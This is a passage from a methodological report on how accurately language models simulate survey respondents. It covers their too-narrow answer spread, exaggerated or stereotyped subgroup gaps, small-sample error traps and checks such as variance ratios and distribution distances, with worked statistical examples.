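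The simulated ratings varied less than the human ones, most noticeably for racial and religious groups. Every simulated average was within one standard deviation of the human one, but that is a lenient margin, since the sampling error of an average from 7,530 people is only about 1% of a standard deviation. The order of the groups from warmest to coldest was largely right.

Regressions showed more serious problems. The researchers estimated how ratings depended on traits such as age, income and party, once with human answers and once with simulated ones. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) reports that 48% of the coefficients differed significantly between the two, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. A political scientist using the simulated data would have got the direction of the relationship wrong for about one coefficient in seven.

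The spread also depended on when the researchers ran the model. They gave ChatGPT the same prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June ratings were close to April's. OpenAI then updated the model on 25 June, and in July the coldest ratings were warmer and the warmest somewhat cooler.

### The Singapore test

ChatGPT 3.5 is old, but newer models have the same problem. In an August 2026 study, Lam and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's answers with those of Singapore respondents to the 2017–2022 World Values Survey. Eight questions were about the effects of immigration, and 19 had respondents rate how justifiable a type of conduct is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The simulated answers varied less than the human ones on every question. The table shows six of the conduct questions, with results from asking the model each question separately instead of all at once.

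| Is it justifiable? | Human average | Simulated average | Human SD | Simulated SD | Ratio of SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 5.05 | 2.99 | 2.08 | 70% |
| Sex before marriage | 3.96 | 4.63 | 2.99 | 1.68 | 56% |
| Divorce | 4.14 | 6.02 | 2.86 | 1.24 | 43% |
| Euthanasia | 4.06 | 4.34 | 3.17 | 1.18 | 37% |
| Death penalty | 4.70 | 5.39 | 2.99 | 0.64 | 21% |
| Benefits fraud | 2.51 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.00 | 0% |

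On seven of the ethical questions and one about immigration, the simulated answers had a standard deviation of zero to two decimal places. GPT-5.4 rated benefits fraud as never justifiable for essentially every persona, while real Singaporeans gave it an average of 2.5. Some of the human spread probably comes from people who misheard the question or answered carelessly, and a simulation of sincere opinion doesn't need to reproduce that. But such mistakes are unlikely to explain most of a gap this large, and a researcher planning a real survey needs to know how much the answers will vary, mistakes included.

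Answers about homosexuality were the exception, with an SD 70% as large as the human one. Lam's team suggest that the model treats homosexuality as the only moral issue still in dispute in Singapore. Another possible explanation is that the personas' religion and age predict views on homosexuality better than views on the death penalty. Removing those traits from the prompt would help to separate the two explanations. Homosexuality also had one of the least accurate averages, 1.7 points too high, so a spread closer to the human one does not guarantee an accurate average.

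The 70% that Lam and colleagues call a share of the variance is actually a ratio of SDs. Variance is the square of the SD, so the simulated answers on homosexuality had about 48% of the human variance. The average SD ratio across all the questions, 24%, corresponds to about 6% of the human variance.

### How narrow answers distort results

The law of total variance shows where the missing variation comes from. For an answer *Y* and a group *G*, it is

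Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *G*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *G*]).

The first term is the average variance within groups, and the second is the variance between the groups' averages. Suppose a population consists of two equal groups that answer on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Human | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Group averages | 2.8 and 3.2 | 2.5 and 3.5 |
| SD within each group | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Variance within groups | 1.44 | 0.09 |
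| Variance between groups | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Total variance | 1.48 | 0.34 |
| Total SD | 1.22 | 0.58 |
| Share of variance explained by group | 3% | 74% |

Both samples average 3.0 overall, so comparing averages would show no problem. The simulated sample's total SD is about half the human sample's, but the total hides two opposite errors. People within each group are far too similar, and the two groups are too far apart, a common problem in simulated samples. Stretching all the simulated answers away from the average until the total SD was right would widen the gap between the groups from 1.0 to 2.1, when the real gap is 0.4.

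Standard errors shrink along with the SD. In a sample of 1,000, the standard error of the average is 0.038 with the human SD and 0.018 with the simulated one. If a researcher used the simulated SD to calculate 95% intervals for a real survey of 1,000 people, the intervals would contain the true average only about 65% of the time, even without any bias.

The effect on statistical power, the probability that a study will detect a real difference, is larger. A survey needs about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the real difference between the two groups. Based on the simulated data, three per group would seem to be enough. But a real survey of that size would have little more than a 5% chance of a "significant" result, and it would have a 5% chance even if the groups did not differ at all.

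The ChatGPT thermometer study calculated how many people a survey would need to detect, with 99% power, that Democrats and Republicans had grown more hostile to each other since 2012. It got 33 people from the simulated ratings, while the human ratings give about 300. The simulated SD was 16.1 points instead of 31.4, which alone cuts the required sample by a factor of 3.8. The simulation also exaggerated the change since 2012 (12.5 points instead of 7.8), which cuts the sample by a further factor of 2.6.

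Different measures of polarisation can lead to opposite conclusions. In the two-group example, the simulated public is less divided than the real one when polarisation is measured by the overall SD, but more divided when it is measured by the gap between groups. If ratings are treated as normally distributed, a randomly drawn member of the higher-scoring group gives a higher rating than a randomly drawn member of the other group about 59% of the time in the human sample and 99% of the time in the simulated one.

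### Why the answers cluster

One explanation is that language models give the most likely answer instead of drawing from a range of plausible ones. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this with GPT-4o and questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. They ran 100 combinations of a persona and a question 50 times each. In 57% of the combinations, the model gave the same answer every time.

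The problem persists even when the prompt gives the correct percentages. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 runs. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of runs. These results are strong evidence for the first explanation, because poor knowledge of public opinion can't account for them.

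Training on human preferences may also make simulated answers vary less. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, which may teach it to settle on one good answer. Jang and colleagues measured this effect using total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to another option for two distributions to match. On five artificial tasks, such as flipping a fair coin, the average distance from the target distribution was 0.19 to 0.20 for three base models with seven to eight billion parameters, and 0.34 to 0.54 for their instruction-tuned versions.

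OLMo-2's developers released a version of the open model from each stage of training, so Jang's team could measure the distance after each one. It rose at every stage, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Instruction tuning also increased the distance for Mistral-7B, whose developers describe no preference training. These results suggest that the problem comes from training for single good answers in general, of which preference training is one part. The team could make these comparisons only for small models, because developers rarely release base versions of the largest ones.

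The third explanation is that personas contain too little information. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* cites three studies in which personas explained little of the variation between individuals. Richer descriptions increase variation. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), simulated answers to a six-question psychological scale averaged 1.24 bits of entropy when the prompt contained no persona, compared with 2.20 bits for human answers. Adding answers from one questionnaire to the prompt raised the average to 2.01 bits. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) also found that simulated respondents varied more on four scales about retirement when their prompts contained a person's earlier answers instead of seven demographic traits.

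But thin personas cannot cause the problem alone. If traits explain little about an opinion, people who share those traits must disagree a lot, and a good simulator would reproduce that disagreement across runs. A thin persona narrows the spread only when the model answers nearly the same way each time it is given that persona. Suppose a persona's traits explain 6% of the variance in people's answers and the model always gives the average answer for people with those traits. The simulated SD would then be √0.06, or 24%, of the human one. The ratio in the Singapore test also averaged 24%, but it varied so much between questions that the match is only suggestive.

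### Answers that are too even

Models can also make the opposite error. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) asked 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey without giving them personas. They recorded the probability of each answer letter and found that the models strongly favoured certain letters, especially A.

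To remove this bias, the researchers presented the options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders, and averaged the results. In their example, a model is asked whether someone has given birth in the past year, and the probability of "Yes" is about 88% when it is option A and about 16% when it is option B. The average is 52%, although most Americans would answer "No". After this adjustment, the base models' answers were close to evenly spread across the options on every question. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but their answers generally had higher entropy than the census answers. GPT-4's answers matched the census most closely, but they were nearer to it than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

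This also affects studies of whose opinions a model represents. If a model spreads its answers almost evenly across the options on every question, it will most resemble whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in both opinion surveys and census data.

Both failings can come from a preference for one option label. A model that always chose the option labeled A would give the same answer in every run of a fixed prompt, so its answers would have no spread. If a researcher shuffled the options between runs, the same model would appear to have evenly divided opinions. Simulated answers can therefore vary widely without containing any information about how people disagree.

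### Attempts to restore the spread

The simplest way to make simulated answers vary more is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At temperature *T*, the probability *p*ₖ of option *k* becomes proportional to *p*ₖ^(1/*T*), so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) points out that this also pulls the average rating towards the middle of the scale. If a model gives the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 1%, 2%, 7%, 20% and 70%, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the standard deviation from 0.79 to 1.20 but lowers the average from 4.56 to 3.99.

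Raising the temperature also does little when the model strongly favours one answer. On some of Jang's artificial tasks, GPT-4o favoured its first choice so heavily that a 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2. On Pew questions, a temperature of 1.5 reduced the distance from the human percentages by only 0.015.

Simulated answers came closer to human ones when researchers used human answers to choose the temperature. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) used half of a human sample to choose among nine temperatures for 1,000 simulated respondents to psychological questionnaires. Raising the temperature brought the spread of answers to each question closer to the human spread. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024), adjusting the temperature of the answer probabilities cut GPT-4's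 distance from human percentages from 0.55 to 0.27 but hardly helped Llama 3 70B.

Asking a model for the distribution of answers works better than having it simulate individual answers. Meister and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate how groups such as Democrats or women would answer questions about politics, values and books. Its distance from the human answers was 0.23 when it stated the percentages and 0.28 when it wrote out a sequence of 30 individual answers. GPT-4's unadjusted answer probabilities had a distance of 0.55, worse than the 0.36 for an even split across the options, which uses no information about the group. Jang's team found a similar advantage with GPT-4o. Its distance was 0.22 when asked once for the population's percentages and 0.46 when it answered as 100 personas, one by one.

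A distance of 0.22 still means that about a fifth of the answers are in the wrong place. A stated distribution also doesn't provide individual respondents. A researcher can draw individual answers from it, but drawing separately for each question loses the connections between a person's answers.

For studies that need individual respondents, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This cut the distance from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost. The gaps between simulated Democrats and Republicans also became more like the real ones (the correlation between simulated and real gaps across questions rose from 0.57 to 0.68). That would not be expected if the added variation were only noise, as the results with shuffled options suggest it could have been.

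Base models avoid some of the damage from later training. However, all three that Jang's team tested failed both artificial tasks with five uneven options, and the base models in the census study spread their answers nearly evenly across the options, whatever the question. Their wider spread may therefore result more from poor prediction than from accurately capturing how people differ.

Fine-tuning on survey data looks more promising. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) and *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) both cite studies in which it brought predicted distributions closer to human ones, with large gains on the World Values Survey. But it doesn't always restore the full spread. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) tested Socrates-DPO, a model trained on responses from social science experiments, on outcomes left out of its training. The model's median SD was 49% of the human one, and its answers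 were too narrowly spread on 92% of outcomes. The training method may be partly responsible, since direct preference optimisation (DPO) rewards a model for favouring one answer over another. In the Baltimore study, Bafna and colleagues found that fine-tuning on an earlier wave helped the model identify which questions would divide people most, though it still underestimated how much they would disagree.

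### Turning free text into ratings

Another approach is to let the model answer in words and convert the text to a rating. Maier, Rismal and colleagues at the consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive developed this in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025). They used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy a new personal care product.

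When GPT-4o had to give a number, it usually chose 3, while most people chose 4 or 5. The researchers measured the match with a similarity score, which is 1 minus the largest gap between the two sets of cumulative percentages. The average score was only 0.26. The new method raised it to 0.88 in three steps:

1. The model writes a short answer as the persona, such as "I'd probably buy it".
2. An embedding model turns this text, and one reference statement for each rating, into lists of numbers whose similarity a computer can measure.
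3. The program subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from all of them and scales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose the similarities to the five reference statements are 0.50, 0.52, 0.56, 0.62 and 0.60. Subtracting the lowest from each leaves 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.10, which gives probabilities of 0%, 7%, 20%, 40% and 33%. The answer counts mostly as a 4 or a 5, but partly as a 2 or a 3.

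A realistic spread of ratings doesn't show that the simulated consumers disagreed realistically, because converting their text to ratings can create spread by itself. In the example above, if every simulated consumer wrote the same sentence, the ratings would still have an SD of about 0.9. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) found that ratings had a variance of 0.87 when semantic similarity was used for the conversion, but only 0.21 to 0.23 when a language model read the text and chose a number.

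When Maier and colleagues removed all demographic information from Gemini 2.0 Flash's prompts, the similarity score rose to 0.91, better than with personas. But the model became much worse at telling popular products from unpopular ones. Its correlation with the human ranking fell from 92% to 50% of the maximum that noise in the human data allows. The researchers had also adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method needs testing on new questions, especially questions about opinions rather than products.

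### How to check the spread

The most direct check is the variance ratio, which is the simulated variance divided by the human variance for the same question. The target is 1. Researchers should calculate the ratio from single answers, because averaging 30 runs per persona removes most of the variation between runs. They should also report it for each question, since an average across questions can hide those on which every simulated answer is the same. On yes-or-no questions, the variance depends entirely on the percentage saying yes, so the overall ratio adds no information beyond that percentage, and the ratio within groups is more informative.

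Two samples can have the same variance and very different answers, so a second check should compare the full distributions. Total variation distance suits options without an order, such as a choice of party. If people split 40–35–25 across three parties and the simulation splits 60–30–10, the distance is (20 + 5 + 15)/2, or 20 percentage points. For rating scales, a measure based on cumulative percentages is better, because mistaking a 4 for a 5 then counts as a smaller error than mistaking a 1 for a 5. With either measure, a useful baseline is the distance between the human answers and an even split across the options.

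A researcher with only one human sample can use the split-half method to estimate how large a distance chance alone would produce. The method randomly divides the sample into two halves, measures the distance between them, and repeats this many times. On an evenly divided yes-or-no question, two halves of 500 people each differ by about 2.5 percentage points on average, so 500 simulated respondents should typically be about that close to either half.

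Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, make a similar comparison with humans across whole questionnaires. For each real person, they measure the distance to the simulated respondent with the most similar answers to 100 questions. They take the 95th percentile of these distances and divide it by the same figure for distances between real people. A ratio of 1 means the simulated sample covers the range of real people as well as another human sample would.

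Six models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored between 1.20 and 1.28 (lower is better) on the US part of the latest World Values Survey, and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the 2024 American National Election Studies. A baseline that drew each answer at random from the human percentages, without trying to make a person's answers consistent, scored better, at 1.16 and 1.25. Larger models such as GPT-5.4 sometimes matched or beat this baseline.

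Kumagae and Kaneko also reverse the comparison and measure how far each simulated respondent is from the nearest real one. For Llama 3.3 70B on the World Values Survey, this reversed ratio was 0.72, while the original ratio was 1.28. Its simulated respondents resembled real people but clustered around typical ones, leaving others without a close match. For Qwen3.5-9B on the election study, both ratios were above 1.2, so many of its respondents were unlike anyone in the human sample. Raising the temperature might help Llama but would probably make Qwen worse.

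## Are subgroups represented accurately?

Simulated respondents often misrepresent subgroups, even when the percentage for the whole population is about right. In most tests, language models make groups look more different from one another than they are. Errors of 20 percentage points or more are common even for a group as large as US Republicans. But some of the most striking published errors come from comparisons with so few real people that chance could explain them.

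### Four ways to misrepresent a group

A simulation can get a group wrong in four ways, and each needs its own test. The examples in this table are invented.

| Error | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong average | 40% of rural residents favour a policy, but 55% of simulated ones do | Simulated percentage minus human percentage, which should be near 0 |
| Exaggerated gap | Rural and urban support differ by 10 points in reality and by 30 in the simulation | Simulated gap divided by human gap, which should be near 1 |
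| Too uniform | Rural residents' ratings have an SD of 2.5, but the simulated ratings have an SD of 0.8 | Simulated variance within the group divided by human variance, which should be near 1 |
| Outsiders' view | Simulated rural residents answer as city people imagine they would | Distance from members' own answers, which should be smaller than the distance from outsiders' imitations |

These errors can occur separately. A model that overestimates average rural and urban ratings by 15 points each still gets the gap between them right. If a model gives every rural resident the real rural average, it gets that average right but shows no disagreement among rural residents. When the real gap is close to zero, researchers should subtract it from the simulated gap instead of dividing by it, since even a small error would produce a very large ratio.

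Testing whether a simulation reflects outsiders' views of a group requires extra human data. Researchers ask the group's members for their own answers and ask other people to answer as if they were members. Suppose 40% of rural residents favour a policy, 65% of city residents favour it when answering as rural residents, and 60% of simulated rural residents favour it. The simulation is 20 points from the group's real opinion but only five points from the outsiders' guess.

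### Whose views the training text contains

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues found large differences between the opinions that models expressed and those of US demographic groups in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). The match was especially poor for older adults, Mormons and widowed people. Describing a group in the prompt helped only modestly and left some groups much better represented than others, according to the summary in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026). The models tested were far weaker than today's. The ranking of groups may also be partly an artefact of answers spread too evenly, a pattern that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found.

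*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) explains why a persona might sound like an outsider to the group it represents. Online text seldom states who wrote it, so a model learns what to associate with a phrase such as "a blind person" from text that mentions blind people, much of it written by sighted people. Training also rewards the most likely answer, which reduces the variety of answers within a group. The study compared four models, including GPT-4, with 3,200 human participants and found both problems. For some identities, the models' answers were closer to outsiders' imitations of the group than to what its members said about themselves.

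A model can match a group's average answer even if it reflects how outsiders imagine the group, because outsiders sometimes guess the average correctly. This error matters most when researchers want to know people's reasons or experiences.

### When traits explain too much

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested whether models treat demographics as more predictive than they are. They used 10 questions from the 2016–2024 waves of the US General Social Survey and 16 from the latest wave of the World Values Survey, covering 63 countries. For each question, four models answered as about 100 real respondents. The personas for the US survey included party and political views, but those for the World Values Survey included only age, sex, education, country and type of settlement.

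The baseline was a lookup table built from half of the human data. For each person in the other half, it predicted the most common answer among people with similar traits. The table below shows how often each method predicted a person's exact answer when the model had to give a single answer. The last two columns show the median "stereotyping index", explained below.

| Method | Accuracy, US | Accuracy, 63 countries | Index, US | Index, 63 countries |
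|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Asking Sonnet for the probability of each option raised its accuracy to 58.9% and 27.7%, but it still did not beat the lookup table. A logistic regression on the same traits reached 62.2% in the US survey. The lookup table and the regression, like the random forest in the Taiwanese study, relied on other people's answers to the same questions.

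The stereotyping index starts from η² (eta squared), the share of the variance in answers that group membership explains:

index = η²(model) − η²(human).

In the General Social Survey, political views explain about 10% of the variance in people's attitudes to gender roles but 60% to 69% of the variance in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figure is 1.5% for people and about 67% for the highest model. These are extreme cases. Across the US survey, a trait typically explained three to eight percentage points more of the variance in the models' answers than in people's (a median index of 0.03 to 0.08).

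A high index can result from exaggerated gaps, groups that are too uniform, or both. The earlier two-group example had both errors, which raised the share of variance explained from 3% to 74%. If that simulation had kept the real gap of 0.4 and only shrunk the SD within groups, the share would still have risen to 31%.

Chen and colleagues therefore also measured the gaps directly. For each question and trait, they calculated the share of each group at the high end of the scale and subtracted the lowest share from the highest. In the US survey, Sonnet's median gap was 2.3 times the human one, and its highest group differed from the human one in 50% of cases. In the international survey, its median gap was 2.5 times the human one, and the highest group differed in 72% of cases. In one extreme example, on whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, the gap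 between education groups was less than five percentage points among human respondents and 74 in Sonnet's simulated responses.

### How much of the exaggeration is chance?

Sample size may explain part of these differences, because small samples make groups look more different than they are. Chen and colleagues calculated the human figures from the full surveys, with 14,704 people in the US data and 91,774 in the international data, but the model figures from only about 100 respondents per question.

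If *k* groups do not differ at all, the expected η² in a sample of *N* people is

(*k* − 1)/(*N* − 1).

With seven political categories and 100 people, this is 6/99, or about 6%, which is as large as the typical index in the US survey. Chance also inflates the gaps between categories. The share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranges from 13% to 24% across the seven categories. Even if it were 18% in all of them, a sample of 100 real people, with about 14 in each category, would show a gap of more than 25 points on average between the highest and lowest categories. In the international data, about 91 people per question represented 63 countries, so most countries had only one or two people.

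Simulated answers usually vary less than human ones, so chance probably adds less to the models' gaps than to those in a human sample of the same size. Chance also can't explain a jump from 1.5% to 67%. But the typical exaggeration could be considerably smaller than a factor of two. The reported bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the respondents, measure scatter but do not remove an upward bias. A fairer comparison would calculate the human figures from the same 100 people, or from many random human samples of that size.

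Sonnet 4.6 had a higher median index than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on both surveys, and Llama 70B had a higher median than Llama 8B. This is some evidence that larger models do not necessarily stereotype less, but it comes from only two pairs of models, all weaker than the best models of late 2026.

Models can exaggerate the gaps between groups and still predict their direction. In the 2026 Baltimore study, Bafna and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 predicted which questions groups would answer differently, and in which direction, for three of the four traits tested. These predictions could help researchers decide which groups to sample more heavily.

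### Party stereotypes

Models simulating US respondents seem to rely on party more than any other trait. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) tested about 30 models, from small open ones to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Each answered 30 policy questions as respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey. The paper compared how much weight each trait received by fitting the same regressions to human and simulated answers. The models relied heavily on party, with much less evidence that they used other traits accurately. A good simulator should use party because it predicts many Americans' opinions, but should not give it more weight than it has among real people.

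Every model had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats. The median error for Republicans ranged from 19.0 points for GPT-5 mini to 33.8 points for a version of EXAONE 3.5. GPT-5 mini's median error for Democrats was 10.9 points. Pew also found especially large errors for Republicans when it tested digital twins, so the problem occurs with more than one way of building personas.

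Simulated respondents might seem most useful for people who are hard to find, such as Black Republicans. Shor and colleagues tested this only with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model:

| Group | People surveyed | Average error (points) | Majority view correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 10.3 | 80% |
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 | 90% |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 | 83% |
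| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 | 50% |

The researchers conclude that models do much worse for rare groups. The average errors only partly support this, since the error for Black Republicans was slightly smaller than for White Republicans. The last column is stronger evidence, because the model identified the majority view of Black Republicans no more than half the time, which is no better than guessing on a question with two sides. This is possibly because it gave them standard Republican answers when their real views were more mixed. Sampling error for 121 people is about 4.5 points, which is too small to explain an error of 27 points but large enough to change which side has a narrow majority.

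Religion may be even harder to simulate than party. In *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human behaviour, scores were 9.9 points lower when models simulated people with a specified level of religiosity than when they simulated the general population. The drop was 5.0 points for groups defined by political affiliation or ideology. The researchers chose questions on which groups differ most, and they describe these drops as a likely upper bound.

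Verasight's THESEUS system pulled both parties towards an even split, so simulations do not always exaggerate partisan differences. Morris and colleagues report average errors of 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 for the whole population. Errors for education groups were smaller, between 7.6 and 9.6 points. Researchers should report whether the simulated gap between groups is too wide or too narrow, because an average of absolute errors does not show the direction.

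### Errors measured on a handful of people

In Verasight's first test, GPT-4o mini simulated 1,500 adults surveyed in June 2025. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) reports an average error of about eight points across racial and age groups on approval of President Trump. The simulation overstated disapproval among Black respondents (85%, compared with 70% in the survey) and understated it among people of "other" races (40%, compared with 60%). The error for Hispanic respondents was four points. FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) also quotes a 30-point error for Pacific Islanders from the research.

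We can be much more confident in the figures for Black respondents than in those for Pacific Islanders. Black adults make up about 12% of the US adult population, so a representative sample of 1,500 would include around 180. The standard error of a 70% result from 180 people is 3.4 points, so chance is very unlikely to produce a 15-point miss.

Pacific Islanders make up well under 1% of the population, so the sample probably contained only a few. Suppose it contained five, and Pacific Islanders overall were evenly divided on the question. A model that gave the correct figure, 50%, would still miss the percentage among those five by 19 points on average, because five people can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. It would miss by 30 points or more in 38% of samples. The 30-point error is therefore very weak evidence about how well GPT-4o mini represents Pacific Islanders, and the survey probably has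 too few of them to validate the model for that group.

### Chile and South Korea

Two studies outside the United States seem to reach opposite conclusions. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) tested four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, on a Chilean survey of 1,482 people interviewed face to face in August and September 2024. It used two prompts and 16 questions, for 128 combinations of model, prompt and question. The best results were for trust in political parties, where three models reached an accuracy of 94.0% and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.911.

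A program that gave everyone the same answer could have achieved exactly this. If 94% of people choose one answer and the program gives it to all of them, its accuracy is 94.0%, its average precision is 0.94², or 0.883, and its F1 score is 0.911. All three numbers match the published ones. The same is true of GPT-4o's results for trust in Congress, where the accuracy was 89.3%. The models had probably learned that Chileans distrust these institutions, which is useful, but the scores are no evidence that they could predict how individual Chileans differ.

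González-Bustamante and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini to look for bias across eight groups defined by sex, age and urban or rural residence. With 16 questions, this made another 128 pairs. The only significant difference was an F1 score 3.4 points higher for people aged 45 to 59 than for those under 30. But similar accuracy across groups does not mean that a model represents each group well. If 90% of both men and women hold the same view, a model that gives everyone that answer will score equally well for both but be wrong about everyone who disagrees. The researchers did not compare the percentages or the spread of answers within groups, and they did not test groups by education or income. They recommend comparing the distributions before concluding that there is no bias.

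The South Korean results are much less favourable. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* reports average errors in 2024 of 18.3 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 15.1 for K-EXAONE across the 14 groups and eight digital services described earlier. Using the overall average for every group would have produced an error of only 11.6 points, so the panel's differences between groups made its estimates worse. Most of the groups contained hundreds of real people, so chance explains little of the error.

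Gemini's errors fit a stereotype that digital services are for the young. It underestimated video streaming among people in their sixties by 64 points, and its streaming error (estimate minus actual figure) fell by about ten points with each additional decade of age. K-EXAONE's errors depended less on age and more on the particular service. It overestimated social network use among women aged 70 and over by 42 points.

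The oldest and smallest groups are not always the worst represented. Gemini's average error across the eight services was 11.5 points for people aged 70 and over but 20.5 points for people in their forties. One likely reason is that fewer of the oldest Koreans use some of these services, so the stereotype is closer to the truth for them. A researcher who checked only the groups that seemed most at risk would have missed the largest errors.

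These studies measured different things, so they do not show that models simulate Chileans more accurately than Koreans. Comparing the two countries would require the same kinds of question and the same measure of error.

### How subgroup errors cancel

A simulation can have an accurate topline and large errors in every group. Suppose group A makes up 60% of the population and group B makes up 40%:

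| | Share of population | Human support | Simulated support | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 40% | 30% | −10 |
| Group B | 40% | 70% | 85% | +15 |
| Everyone | 100% | 52% | 52% | 0 |

Weighted by population share, the group errors add up to 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 15 = 0. But the average absolute error is 12 points, and the gap between the groups has grown from 30 points to 55.

These errors reappear when the mix of people changes. In a district that is 70% group B, true support is 61%, but the simulation predicts 68.5%. A company that checked its simulator against national polls could therefore be badly wrong about a city or its own customers.

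Gemini 3 Flash shows a similar pattern in the data from Shor and colleagues. Its median topline error over the 30 policy questions was 6.7 points, among the lowest of all the models. But it was one of the worst models for party groups, with median errors of 20.0 points for Democrats, 13.6 for independents and 33.3 for Republicans.

The average absolute error across groups, weighted by size, is always at least as large as the topline error, because errors in opposite directions cancel only in the topline. Larger subgroup errors are therefore unsurprising by themselves. The useful comparison is with the errors from a baseline for the same groups, such as giving each one the overall percentage.

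The estimate for a small group can also be badly wrong without moving the topline much, even if no other group's error offsets it. For a group that makes up 2% of the population, a 30-point error changes the topline by only 0.6 points.

### Reporting the worst group

An average error across groups can hide a large error for one group, so Kim and Cho also reported the largest group error in the Korean study. Averaged over the eight services, it was 42.5 points for Gemini, more than twice its average error, and 29.7 points for K-EXAONE, almost twice its average error. The gap between the most overestimated and most underestimated groups was 49.6 points for Gemini, or 39.5 without the mismatched teenage groups.

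Chance inflates the largest subgroup error more than any other. Suppose a survey contains 20 groups of 50 people each, opinion in every group is evenly divided, and a model predicts every group's true percentage exactly. The worst group will still typically seem to be off by about 15 points, because percentages from samples of 50 people are noisy. This apparent error grows as more groups are added.

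Researchers can avoid the problem by splitting the human sample at random, then using one half to find the group with the largest error and the other half to measure that group's error. If the original error was mostly due to chance, it will shrink in the second half. Choosing the groups before seeing any results also prevents researchers from searching for an unusually good or bad one.

Publishing the number of people and an interval for each group lets readers judge the evidence. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) does this for a fine-tuned simulator. The distance between simulated and human answers was 0.31 for 365 liberals (95% interval 0.24 to 0.39) and 0.27 for 215 conservatives (0.22 to 0.37). The intervals overlap so much that the simulator could easily represent liberals better, even though the measured distance was smaller for conservatives.

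Measuring a group's error on an evenly divided question to within five points takes nearly 400 people from that group. For smaller groups, researchers can use partial pooling to combine evidence from related groups, but this assumes that the model makes similar errors across those groups. That assumption can fail. GPT-3.5 Turbo had similar average errors for Black and White Republicans, but it identified the majority view far less often for one group than for the other.

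## Do answers to different questions fit together as they do in people?

Simulated respondents' answers usually do not fit together as people's do. Their opinions tend to be more orderly than those of real people and to follow too closely from the traits in the persona. In other tests, answers to related questions are barely correlated. Both errors can occur even when the percentages for each question are correct. Simple statistical methods, given answers from about a hundred people, have so far reproduced the relationships between people's answers at least as well as the language models tested against them.

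### Why correct percentages are not enough

Researchers who study values usually average the answers to several questions into a scale, check how the scales relate to one another, and compare groups or countries. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, basic values form a circle. Neighbours such as tradition and security correlate positively, while opposites such as security and stimulation correlate negatively. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) describes these negative correlations as very important to the theory.

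Suppose a survey asks whether the government should reduce income differences (A) and whether it should raise taxes on high earners (B):

| Answers | People | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 40% | 10% |
| Yes to A only | 10% | 40% |
| Yes to B only | 10% | 40% |
| No to both | 40% | 10% |
| Total yes to A | 50% | 50% |
| Total yes to B | 50% | 50% |
| Correlation | +0.6 | −0.6 |

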